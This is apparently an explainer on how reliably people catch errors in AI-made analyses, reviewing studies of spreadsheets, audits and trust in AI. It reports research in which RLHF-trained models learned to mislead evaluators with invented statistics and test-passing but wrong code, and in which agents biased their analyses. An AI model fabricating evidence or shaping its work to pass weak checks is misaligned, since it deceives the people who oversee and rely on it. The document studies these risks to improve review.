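Experiments have given this belief little support. In his 2000 paper, Panko mentions an unpublished comparison in which spreadsheets with all their inputs in one section had almost the same error rate as those without one. He adds that such a section may make inspection harder, because the reviewer must read the logic in one place and the numbers in another. *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time* (2011) tested range names, which let a formula read =Sales*TaxRate instead of =B4*F2. Two experiments found no evidence that the names made spreadsheets by novice and intermediate users more reliable.

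However, these studies asked whether a tidy practice prevents errors, whereas the colleague treats tidiness as a sign that the analyst was careful. A careful analyst may produce both straight columns and correct formulas even if straight columns don't prevent errors. To test this, researchers could have one group rate the neatness of a large set of working spreadsheets and another group inspect the same spreadsheets for errors.

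If neatness were unrelated to accuracy in human work, the colleague's habit of skimming neat work would already have led him to miss more errors, and he would have caught 50 percent of the wrong forecasts instead of 61. Switching to AI would still lower his rate to 40 percent, because he would now skim everything, but the drop would be about half as large.

### Training a model to win approval

AI-made work may also be hard to check because of how developers train the models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters miss some errors, the training rewards answers with those errors along with correct ones.

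Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious, and raters catch 80 percent of those, while the other half are subtle, and raters catch 20 percent of those. The raters catch 50 percent overall. Obvious errors score badly, so training makes them rarer. If the total number of errors stays the same but nine in ten are now subtle, the raters catch only 26 percent. This can happen even if the model has no intent to mislead.

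Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two models, both small and old by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model to score highly on a predictor of people's judgements on similar questions, and separately on a predictor of general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because in a pilot study, people checking programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

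Then 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience judged the code. The readers had three minutes per question and saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

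The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted and the implied detection rate. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Detection rate, before | Detection rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on similar questions | 41.0 percent | 65.1 percent | 59 percent | 35 percent |
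| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7 percent | 70.2 percent | 53 percent | 30 percent |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 percent | 47.9 percent | 70 percent | 52 percent |

Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers' accuracy. On the reading task, people who read the trained model's arguments rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance.

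The reviewers don't seem to have relaxed and skimmed, as people usually worry they will when work is polished. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model's arguments became more polished. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

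After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. People therefore relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that people looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This result shows a model's errors shifting towards those its checkers miss, but it isn't evidence about the effect of polish.

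The time limits probably increased the effect on reading. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Readers had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever parts of the passage they could find. A colleague with an hour and access to the accounts is in a better position, although one with twelve minutes may not be.

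The effect also depends on what the training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Developers can reward correctness where an answer is easy to verify, as with a sum, but this is harder to do for the choice of a forecasting method. The manager shouldn't subtract 24 points from her colleague's detection rate because of this experiment, but she can reasonably conclude that an AI model's errors may be harder to catch if its training rewarded answers for passing a quick check like her colleague's.

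### Plausible code and the feeling of understanding

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers can easily believe they understand AI-generated code when they don't. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this requirement a control gate. A reviewer can approve an AI-generated change that has passed its automated tests without meeting that requirement.

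He draws on psychology to explain why reviewers may miss errors. People often think they understand how a device such as a sewing machine works until someone asks them to explain it. People with less skill also tend to overrate their ability, so he expects junior programmers to be at greater risk. He adds that human errors have many causes, from slips to overload, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. A language model builds its code from likely next pieces of text, so even its faulty code looks plausible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes the errors even easier to miss.

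Spinellis argues from existing research and offers no new data on how many errors reviewers miss. The argument also needs a qualification, since someone who reviews a coworker's change didn't have to understand it in order to write it either. But the coworker usually did, whereas perhaps nobody has understood an AI-generated change.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how well they understand spreadsheets. In *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability* (2012), 40 spreadsheet users at the investment firm Robeco rated how well they understood a series of formulas, explained them and listed the cells they referred to. Their ratings matched their explanations fairly well. But the typical user rated several formulas as easy enough to change, yet did not reliably find all the cells those formulas used. A reviewer who checks an AI-made formula by asking whether it makes sense may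 correctly understand what it is meant to do but miss that it includes the wrong row. Robeco's staff overrated their understanding without any AI involved, so human-review baselines probably already include some of this false confidence. AI-made work would lower detection further only if it made reviewers more falsely confident than human work does.

Experience may not teach people to stop trusting polish. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 35 students who had each built a spreadsheet alone how likely it was to contain an error. Their average answer was 18 percent, but 86 percent of the spreadsheets had one. He also reviewed research showing that experts' confidence matches their accuracy only when they get regular, detailed feedback. Expert bridge players, who learn the result of every hand and analyse it, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers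 see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge no better than lay people. A colleague who approves polished forecasts and rarely hears which were wrong is more like the dealer, and may keep trusting polish for years.

### When clear structure helps

A clear analysis can be easier to check, so the manager has reason to prefer clear forecasts to messy ones. The programming experiment supports this. When the earlier model wrote a wrong program, it often put each task in its own function, and people could find the faulty one. They lost that advantage when the code became tangled.

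So presentation can help reviewers or mislead them, and an experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would prepare plain and polished versions of a set of correct and wrong analyses, with the same numbers and errors in both, and randomly assign reviewers to one version. They would need to measure false alarms as well as detection. The invented results below show why, with ability (*d*′) and threshold (*c*) calculated using signal detection formulas.

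| Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Ability, *d*′ | Threshold, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 percent | 15 percent | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Polished, and clearer | 70 percent | 10 percent | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Polished, but only more persuasive | 45 percent | 8 percent | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the presentation helps reviewers distinguish errors from correct work. In the third, reviewers flag less of everything, including the errors. False alarms fall in both cases, so a company that counted only those might conclude from the third that its reviewers had become more accurate. Real polish could have both effects, for instance by making formulas easier to follow and reviewers less suspicious.

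Until someone runs such a test on her team's forecasts, the manager can ask whether each feature of the presentation gives her colleague something to check. In the sales example, where Baker's order appeared twice, bold headings and a confident paragraph about strong sales in York would give him nothing to check. A line showing that three orders went into the join and four rows came out would expose the error. The code that ran the join should produce that line, because an AI model writing the count in its commentary could make it up, as the reading model did with its statistics.

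## Do reviewers know where an AI is likely to go wrong?

On the manager's old team, the colleague who checked an analyst's forecast knew she was new to currency conversions, so he read those closely and skimmed the sales totals, which she had done for years. If a growth rate looked odd, he could ask her what she meant by it. His beliefs about where and why she made mistakes formed a mental model, which he used to decide how to spend his hour.

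He has no such history with the AI model. He may rely on what he knows about human analysts, or on his experience with a chatbot at home, and either could lead him to check the wrong part of the forecast.

### What auditors gain from knowing the preparer

The closest evidence on human work comes from auditing, where senior staff review the workpapers (records of tests and conclusions) that junior staff prepare. In *The Effects of Familiarity with the Preparer and Task Complexity*, Asare and McDaniel (1996) studied classification errors, which are wrong decisions about one item in a sample, such as an invoice, and conclusion errors, which are wrong conclusions about all the items the sample represents.

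Reviewers who didn't know the preparer redid more of the work but found no more classification errors than those who did know the preparer. On a complex task, reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors, but familiarity made no difference on a routine task. The errors that persist in stronger AI models, such as choosing an unsuitable method, look more like conclusion errors than classification errors, so a reviewer's unfamiliarity with the AI may matter most for those errors.

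Knowing the author can also mislead reviewers. In *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* (Tan and Jamal, 2001), audit managers rated memos by two members of their own teams, one whom the firm considered outstanding and one whom it considered average. Average managers preferred the outstanding colleague's memos when they could see the names, but not when the names were hidden. Outstanding managers did not show this bias. Every manager saw the named versions first, so practice may have affected the second round. However, *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations* also found that a subordinate's past record influenced how both accountants and non-accountants judged current work.

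Even experienced auditors can misjudge the abilities of people they work with. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners which planted errors their managers and seniors would find. The partners were overconfident. They predicted performance better on simple mechanical errors than on conceptual ones, and no better on important errors than on unimportant ones.

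The spreadsheet experiments didn't depend on knowing an author's habits. Panko's sixty students checked a spreadsheet that a researcher had seeded with errors, so they had no particular author's habits to go on. The manager therefore can't conclude that the 60 percent rate will fall just because her colleague no longer knows the author. It could fall if he loses his more general sense of how people make mistakes.

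### Do AI mistakes cluster?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a reviewer's general sense of where mistakes are likely doesn't work for AI. They say people make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. They say a language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times, without clustering around particular topics, and the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

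Suppose a forecast has ten sections and ten errors. The colleague has time to read two sections closely, where he finds 60 percent of the errors. He skims the other eight and finds 20 percent of the errors in them.

| Where the errors are | What he reads closely | Errors he finds |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's forecast: 8 in tax and currency, 2 elsewhere | Tax and currency | 52 percent |
| AI-made forecast: 1 in every section | Tax and currency | 28 percent |
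| AI-made forecast: 8 in seasonality and pricing, none in tax or currency | Tax and currency | 20 percent |
| The same AI-made forecast | Seasonality and pricing | 52 percent |

If Schneier and Sanders are right, the second row applies, and the reviewer can't get above 28 percent whichever sections he chooses. If AI errors do cluster, in different places from human errors, his old habits will work even less well, but he can recover the whole loss by learning where to look.

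Current evidence suggests that AI errors cluster in certain types of question, since GPT-5.4 got far more predictive questions wrong than descriptive ones on SDABench. Schneier and Sanders claimed in January 2025 that AI errors don't cluster, but they relied on examples instead of error counts, and models were weaker then.

The clusters of AI errors don't closely match the human ones, though. LeGris and colleagues ranked 400 grid puzzles by how often people solved them, and separately by how often each of four AI set-ups did. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation between people and each AI set-up was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between the AI set-ups it was 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four were the same model at different levels of effort.

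People and models have more in common in everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong but did well when the soup was on the stove. People answered 71 percent of the questions correctly. The model that best matched them, the small gemma-4-12b, tended to struggle with the same categories of question.

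GPT-5.2 (87 percent) and DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent) were more accurate than people, but their answers matched the pattern of human answers less well. If that holds for data analysis, a reviewer's sense of what is difficult becomes a worse guide to where an AI will go wrong as models improve.

But experts can sometimes tell where a model will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, probably including how a brand-new product will do, so the colleague can reasonably be wary of that forecast whoever made it. His sense of difficulty helps much less with a task he finds trivial, such as joining two tables, where an AI model may still count an order twice.

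### What one right answer suggests about the next

Reviewers also form beliefs about an AI model from the work they have already checked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, such as law, arithmetic and logic.

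Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to do so. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict people's changes of belief, and compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. The score they used rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones:

score = (sum of *b* over right answers + *α* × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers) ÷ (number right + *α* × number wrong)

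Here *b* is the belief that the model will answer correctly, and *α* is the harm of trusting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. If *α* is 1, a person would rely on the model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but if *α* is 99, they would need to be 99 percent sure.

| Model | Score, 50 percent cut-off | Score, 99 percent cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
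| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the lower cut-off and the worst at the higher one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because people see them do well on one task and expect too much of them on others. In one example, a model calculated an economic quantity correctly, then failed a basic arithmetic problem.

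The reversal is real but very small, with a difference of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca. The level of the scores matters more. At the strict cut-off, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the answers that were wrong. A score of about 0.38 therefore means that people would have given the models, weak and strong alike, a roughly 60 percent chance of being right on the questions they got wrong.

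These models are old, and the strict-cut-off scores depend on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. People may also have learned more about AI since. Still, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar habit in later research by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people assumed that the same things would be difficult for a language model as for a human.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over between different tasks. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the three. When participants finished one task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they started the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate.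 At that rate, a colleague who believes an AI model gets 95 percent of sales summaries right would initially expect its forecasts to be 9 to 12 points more accurate than if they believed it got 65 percent of the summaries right.

Participants then corrected their beliefs about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Suppose the colleague starts out believing that 80 percent of forecasts are right, as firmly as if he had already checked ten and found eight right. He then checks ten more and finds only four right. Under Bayes' rule his estimate would fall to 60 percent (12 right out of 20), but at half speed it would fall only to 70 percent.

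### Too much trust and too much suspicion

Automation bias can arise when trust from one task carries over to another. The colleague has good reason to trust the AI model's summaries, but he comes to believe the model is reliable in general, so he accepts a forecast he should have checked. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it was, and that belief lagged behind the evidence.

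Distrust can also spread from one algorithm to another. Biswas and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a few mistakes lose more trust than the mistakes justify. They also cite a study in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

An AI's odd mistakes may do the most damage. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed people images of railway scenes in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people near the tracks. The AI sometimes missed someone who was hard to see, which Müller calls a plausible miss, and sometimes missed someone in plain sight. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated the AI's performance in sequences of ten images on a scale from 0 to 100.

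| What the AI did | Rating of the whole sequence | Average rating of its single images |
|---|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95 | 95 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66 | 75 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 54 | 69 |

Participants penalized obvious misses more, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, however subtle the miss. They also judged a sequence of images more harshly than the same images separately, and the gap was largest for obvious misses. A few bad images seem to have lowered their opinion of the rest, just as one absurd error early in a report might make a reviewer distrust all of it.

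Participants also judged the AI on how well it assessed danger, although an instruction video had told them that it only detected people and couldn't assess danger. When it missed a hard-to-see person, they gave it 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if the person was far away and off the tracks. They judged it as they might judge a train driver, who would be expected to notice danger. A reviewer may similarly assume that an AI model building a sales forecast knows which customers matter most to the company, because any analyst on the team would.

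Müller measured ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether suspicious people find more errors. Suspicion might well help if it made reviewers check the whole analysis more closely. But they may search for the kind of absurd error they have already seen and miss that the forecast uses a sensible-looking method that doesn't suit the data.

### Can a reviewer learn an AI model's habits?

A reviewer can quickly learn large differences in how often an AI is wrong on different tasks, but small differences take much longer to learn. If 65 percent of its forecasts are wrong and he checks five thoroughly, he will almost certainly notice a problem, because the chance that all five are right is about half a percent (0.35⁵). If 5 percent of its summaries are wrong, he has a 36 percent chance of checking 20 without finding an error (0.95²⁰), and he could easily conclude that they are always right.

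He also learns only from the errors he finds. If he catches most wrong totals and almost no omissions, he will conclude that the AI gets totals wrong and spend even more time on them. The manager could correct this by having someone else check a sample more thoroughly and show him what he missed.

Audit research suggests that the kind of feedback matters. In *Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence*, feedback about a particular colleague made auditors less overconfident about that colleague only if they had worked together before. If they hadn't, feedback about a group's average performance worked instead. With a new AI model, the manager could first give her colleague typical error rates for each type of task, then results from her own team's forecasts once he has some experience with the model.

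That experience may suddenly go out of date. A human analyst usually changes gradually, and the colleague can see it happening. An AI company can replace a model without the forecasts looking any different. For example, bad joins became rare after the upgrade to Yan and colleagues' data agent, so having learned to look for them would have helped a reviewer less.

If the model were updated, the manager's colleague wouldn't have to learn its weak spots from scratch. The models in the puzzle study agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard much more than they agreed with people, so one model's weak spots are probably a better guide to the next model's than an analyst's are. But the manager should treat an update as a new author, and have her colleague check a few analyses of each type closely before he returns to his usual routine.

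### Does asking the AI for its reasons help?

An analyst can answer questions with information that isn't in the file. If her colleague asks why December is missing, she may tell him that the invoices hadn't arrived. An AI model will also answer, but Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can make up plausible explanations for their mistakes, much as Wen and colleagues' reading model invented evidence.

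When Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of participants the same questions twice, the participants also tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. A human author's confident explanation therefore isn't proof that her analysis is right either, but a reviewer who has worked with her for years may know when to doubt it.

Asking the AI model how sure it is might help a reviewer decide what to check first. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but that most could predict their own successes better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, which is a concern for agents that build a whole forecast. In *SciPredict*, the models' confidence didn't separate their right predictions from their wrong ones. A high confidence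 rating is therefore no reason to skip a check, though a low one is worth following up.

He can also do something no analyst would put up with, which is to ask for the same forecast many times. Schneier and Sanders recommend this, with slightly different wording each time. Whether it works depends on the kind of error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

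Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose sales will grow by 4 percent. One AI model forecasts 1, 7, 1 and 7 percent in four runs, so its average is right, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Another forecasts 7 percent every time, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but repeating the question reveals only the first model's errors.

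The second kind of error is common enough to worry about, since the AI runs in the finance study often made identical choices. To look for it, the colleague should ask what the agent did, such as which method it used and which rows it left out. He can then check the answers against the code and decide for himself whether the choices suit the data.

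## What have studies of people reviewing AI-made analyses found?

A colleague who reads code and has the data can check an agent's choices against its code. Many people who receive AI-made analyses see only a result and a few paragraphs of explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well such readers find flaws.

### Reading the explanation without the code

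The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. Each read an AI model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company, and listed whatever was wrong or missing. The questions resembled those a manager might ask, such as how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200.

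Participants had reason to be suspicious, because a highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Virk and Liu also edited the explanations by hand to match the code, so the only remaining flaws were in the approach itself.

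Even so, no flaw was found consistently across participants. Many were found by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad decision were missed by everyone.

| What the AI was asked | Flaw in its answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| How sales would change at the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates | It ignored seasonality | A minority |
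| How to set factors such as advertising to maximise sales | It never looked beyond past levels | Nobody |
| Which new variables would help predict sales | It left out useful ones | Nobody |

Most of these flaws could be spotted without statistics, since someone who works in marketing presumably knows that televisions sell well before holidays. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. But the flaws that participants missed were mostly omissions, which Panko's students also tended to miss in a spreadsheet made by a person. The technical setting may therefore be only part of the problem.

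Technical language did make the AI's answers harder to judge on some tasks. Asked to choose a model for predicting sales, the AI picked the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. This is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales, so a typical miss is roughly its square root, about 11,600. Whether that is good depends on how large weekly sales are, which the AI didn't explain. A marketing associate saw no obvious flaw in the method, while a chief marketing officer objected that nothing backed up the results.

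Participants also raised false alarms. One wanted the AI to set aside more data for testing its model than for building it, which reverses the usual practice.

Because the layout might have been to blame, Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 participants and new AI answers. Each participant saw four answers broken into numbered steps, and four that also listed two alternatives to each step. Nine people saw each version of a task. The table shows how many noticed that the AI had tried only one price.

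| Version of the answer | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs, first survey | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

People given numbered steps did clearly better on only this one flaw, and even that result could be due to chance. If the format made no difference, a gap at least as large as 5 of 10 versus 8 of 9 would appear about one time in seven (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The people who saw alternatives also had numbered steps, and they did no better than the first group.

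The alternatives may have helped on four of the eight tasks, where the people who saw them found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps seeing other options made people more critical in general. Virk and Liu call this early evidence, which is fair given nine people per version.

Their results don't yield a detection rate, because the list of flaws included only those the researchers and participants happened to notice, and the total number is unknown. The AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, was no longer a leading one in 2025, and a stronger model would probably make different mistakes. The participants resemble the manager more than her colleague, because she reads the commentary without opening the code. These results give her a reason not to count her reading as a second review.

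### What makes an analyst stop and check?

Reviewers with the data and the code have more information to check an analysis against. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 Microsoft employees check analyses during video calls of about an hour. The participants included program managers, software engineers and a finance manager, and 13 of the 22 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming.

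The researchers asked participants to imagine that an intern had given a question to an AI assistant and wasn't sure whether the answer was right. The answers came from Code Interpreter, an early data-analysis tool from OpenAI. Participants could read its explanation and code next to the original data and the tables produced at each step, which they could sort and filter. Eight of the ten analyses were wrong. In one, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units when it should have counted distinct products.

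Gu and colleagues recorded 52 reviews and distinguished between following the AI's steps to see what it had done and looking at the data to see whether it made sense. Participants began with the steps in 41 of the 52 reviews. On 31 occasions someone noticed a possible problem but hadn't confirmed an error, and on 17 of those they looked at the data next.

What made them suspicious was often something they already knew, or a mismatch between two things on the screen:

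- Asked for the top five Nivea products, the AI had left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men", which participants spotted in the data.
- A list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*.
- One participant thought that 2,800 flights to a city sounded like a lot for one day.

Virk and Liu's participants tended to miss omissions, but the omission of Nivea Men was easier to see because participants here could open a table containing the brand name. A reviewer who reads only the explanation has no such table, so giving reviewers the source data may raise their detection rate for omissions in particular.

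Participants also seemed to notice errors faster when the AI had written down its assumptions. In a question about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it assumed a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. This assumption was wrong, and participants could challenge it directly. In other tasks, the AI made similar assumptions without writing them down.

Knowing the programming language mattered less than one might expect. One participant with no Python experience worked out how to answer the question in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments.

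Some checks gave false reassurance. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then approved the wrong answer because it matched. The expectation came from the same source as the error, so the comparison couldn't have exposed the error. The colleague could make the same mistake with the sales total of 1,300 if he worked out the expected total from the agent's joined table.

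The paper gives no overall detection rate, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 reviews. Gu and colleagues identify the task and participant for 29 of those reviews, 25 of wrong analyses and 4 of correct ones. The other five could be either. Participants therefore noticed a possible problem in 25 to 30 of the 39 reviews of a wrong analysis, or 64 to 77 percent, and in at least 4 of the 13 reviews of a correct one.

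The true detection rate is probably lower than that range, because participants could notice something odd without finding the error. The conditions were also favourable. Participants had just done a practice task with an error in it, could work at their own pace, and talked through their reasoning with a researcher. The tasks covered only operations such as filtering and grouping, so the study can't show how often analysts would question the choice of a forecasting method.

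### Ten emissions tables and 2,784 reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower task, which let them measure detection properly. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a sentence like "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, other than those from the electricity it buys. Participants marked each number as correct or incorrect.

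The researchers wrote these numbers by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models had made in an earlier project. This let them control where the errors were, and it means the experiment tests how people respond to work labelled as an AI's.

| Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82 percent |
| Number from the wrong year or scope | About 77 percent |
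| Number that breaks a definition rule | 31 percent |

Every screen showed the definition rules at the bottom, such as that a number had to cover the whole company or be in tonnes. Participants still missed more than two thirds of the errors that required them to apply such a rule. Only 21 percent recognised that a number from BlackBerry was correct, because doing so required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The rest wrongly marked it as an error.

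If the four kinds of error (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately) were equally common, reviewers would catch about 67 percent of errors overall, close to the 63 percent that Panko's students caught. They would catch a smaller share in work where broken rules were more common. These rates come from people checking one number at a time, usually in about a minute, so they can't replace the colleague's own rates in a forecast. But they show the familiar gap in detection between slips and errors of understanding, in work that reviewers believed came from an AI.

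The rates here come from the 2025 preprint of a paper that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

#### When flagging an error takes more work

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to type the right number whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer numbers as wrong than the others did, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms.

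This sounds like people avoiding extra work, and the researchers read it that way. But participants who had to type a correction were right slightly more often overall, 68 percent of the time compared with 66 percent. (In a fuller analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, the difference disappeared.) The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, of which four had wrong numbers and three had correct ones. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*,

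accuracy = (4*d* + 3(1 − *f*)) ÷ 7

If accuracy rises even though *d* falls, *f* must have fallen by more than four thirds of the drop in *d*. Perhaps some people found that the AI's number was correct when they had to look up the right one. So the requirement may have made people lazier, more careful, or both.

The manager probably cares more about missed errors than about false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether numbers are correct and another fix the ones the first group flags. The colleague could mark suspicious formulas and leave the repairs to someone else, so that questioning a formula doesn't create work for him.

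#### Do sceptics make better reviewers?

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall. Their attitudes predicted performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers measured these attitudes with a six-question survey a week earlier, but only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants took it. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them find errors.

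Sceptics also raised more false alarms, so part of their advantage may be a readiness to flag things, which improves accuracy when most of the numbers are wrong. Suppose sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the errors and wrongly flag 10 points more of the correct numbers. Their accuracy rises by 1.4 points if four of seven numbers are wrong, but falls by 9 points if 5 of 100 are wrong. In the second case, sceptics would still catch more of the errors, but they would spend far more of their time on correct work.

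#### Early impressions and bonuses

Half of the participants saw three correct numbers first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other seven. That is mildly encouraging, since people who saw three correct numbers didn't become careless. But the task had only ten tables, and a reviewer who has approved twenty good forecasts over several months may respond differently.

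A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference either. The most accurate tenth of participants received £0.75 on top of their pay of £1.95, which averages about 7.5 pence per participant. Because the bonus was so small, this result is weak evidence about whether a larger one would work. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying as hard as they could and were limited by the difficulty of the tables.

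### Choosing one analysis out of a hundred

In all three of these studies, reviewers could in principle have found the flaw by examining the material they had closely enough. Miao, Pritchard and Zou studied a problem that a reviewer might never find in the finished report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026).

For each of four questions, researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data but different beliefs. One question, on which researchers disagree, was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. A short paragraph told some agents that they held an anti-immigration view and others that they held a pro-immigration view. All of them had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and nobody asked them for a particular result. The other three questions concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and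 gut bacteria and body weight.

Each agent worked in ten rounds, in each of which it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 models to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, there were 160 reports.

Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

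After the first round, the two groups had nearly identical results, but the agents' logs show that they interpreted them differently. One anti-immigration agent treated a negative estimate as a finding. A pro-immigration agent with a nearly identical estimate attributed it to differences between countries and planned a model that adjusted for them. A good statistician might well have made that adjustment, but the agents made it when a result went against their assigned belief. The gap widened over the ten rounds as the groups tried different models, and again at the end, because agents tended to report a model that suited their belief better than their average one did.

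Many of the choices were defensible, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. Models that used the number living there mostly showed that immigration reduces support for welfare, and models that used the number arriving more often showed the opposite. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to use the number arriving.

#### Did expert reviewers object?

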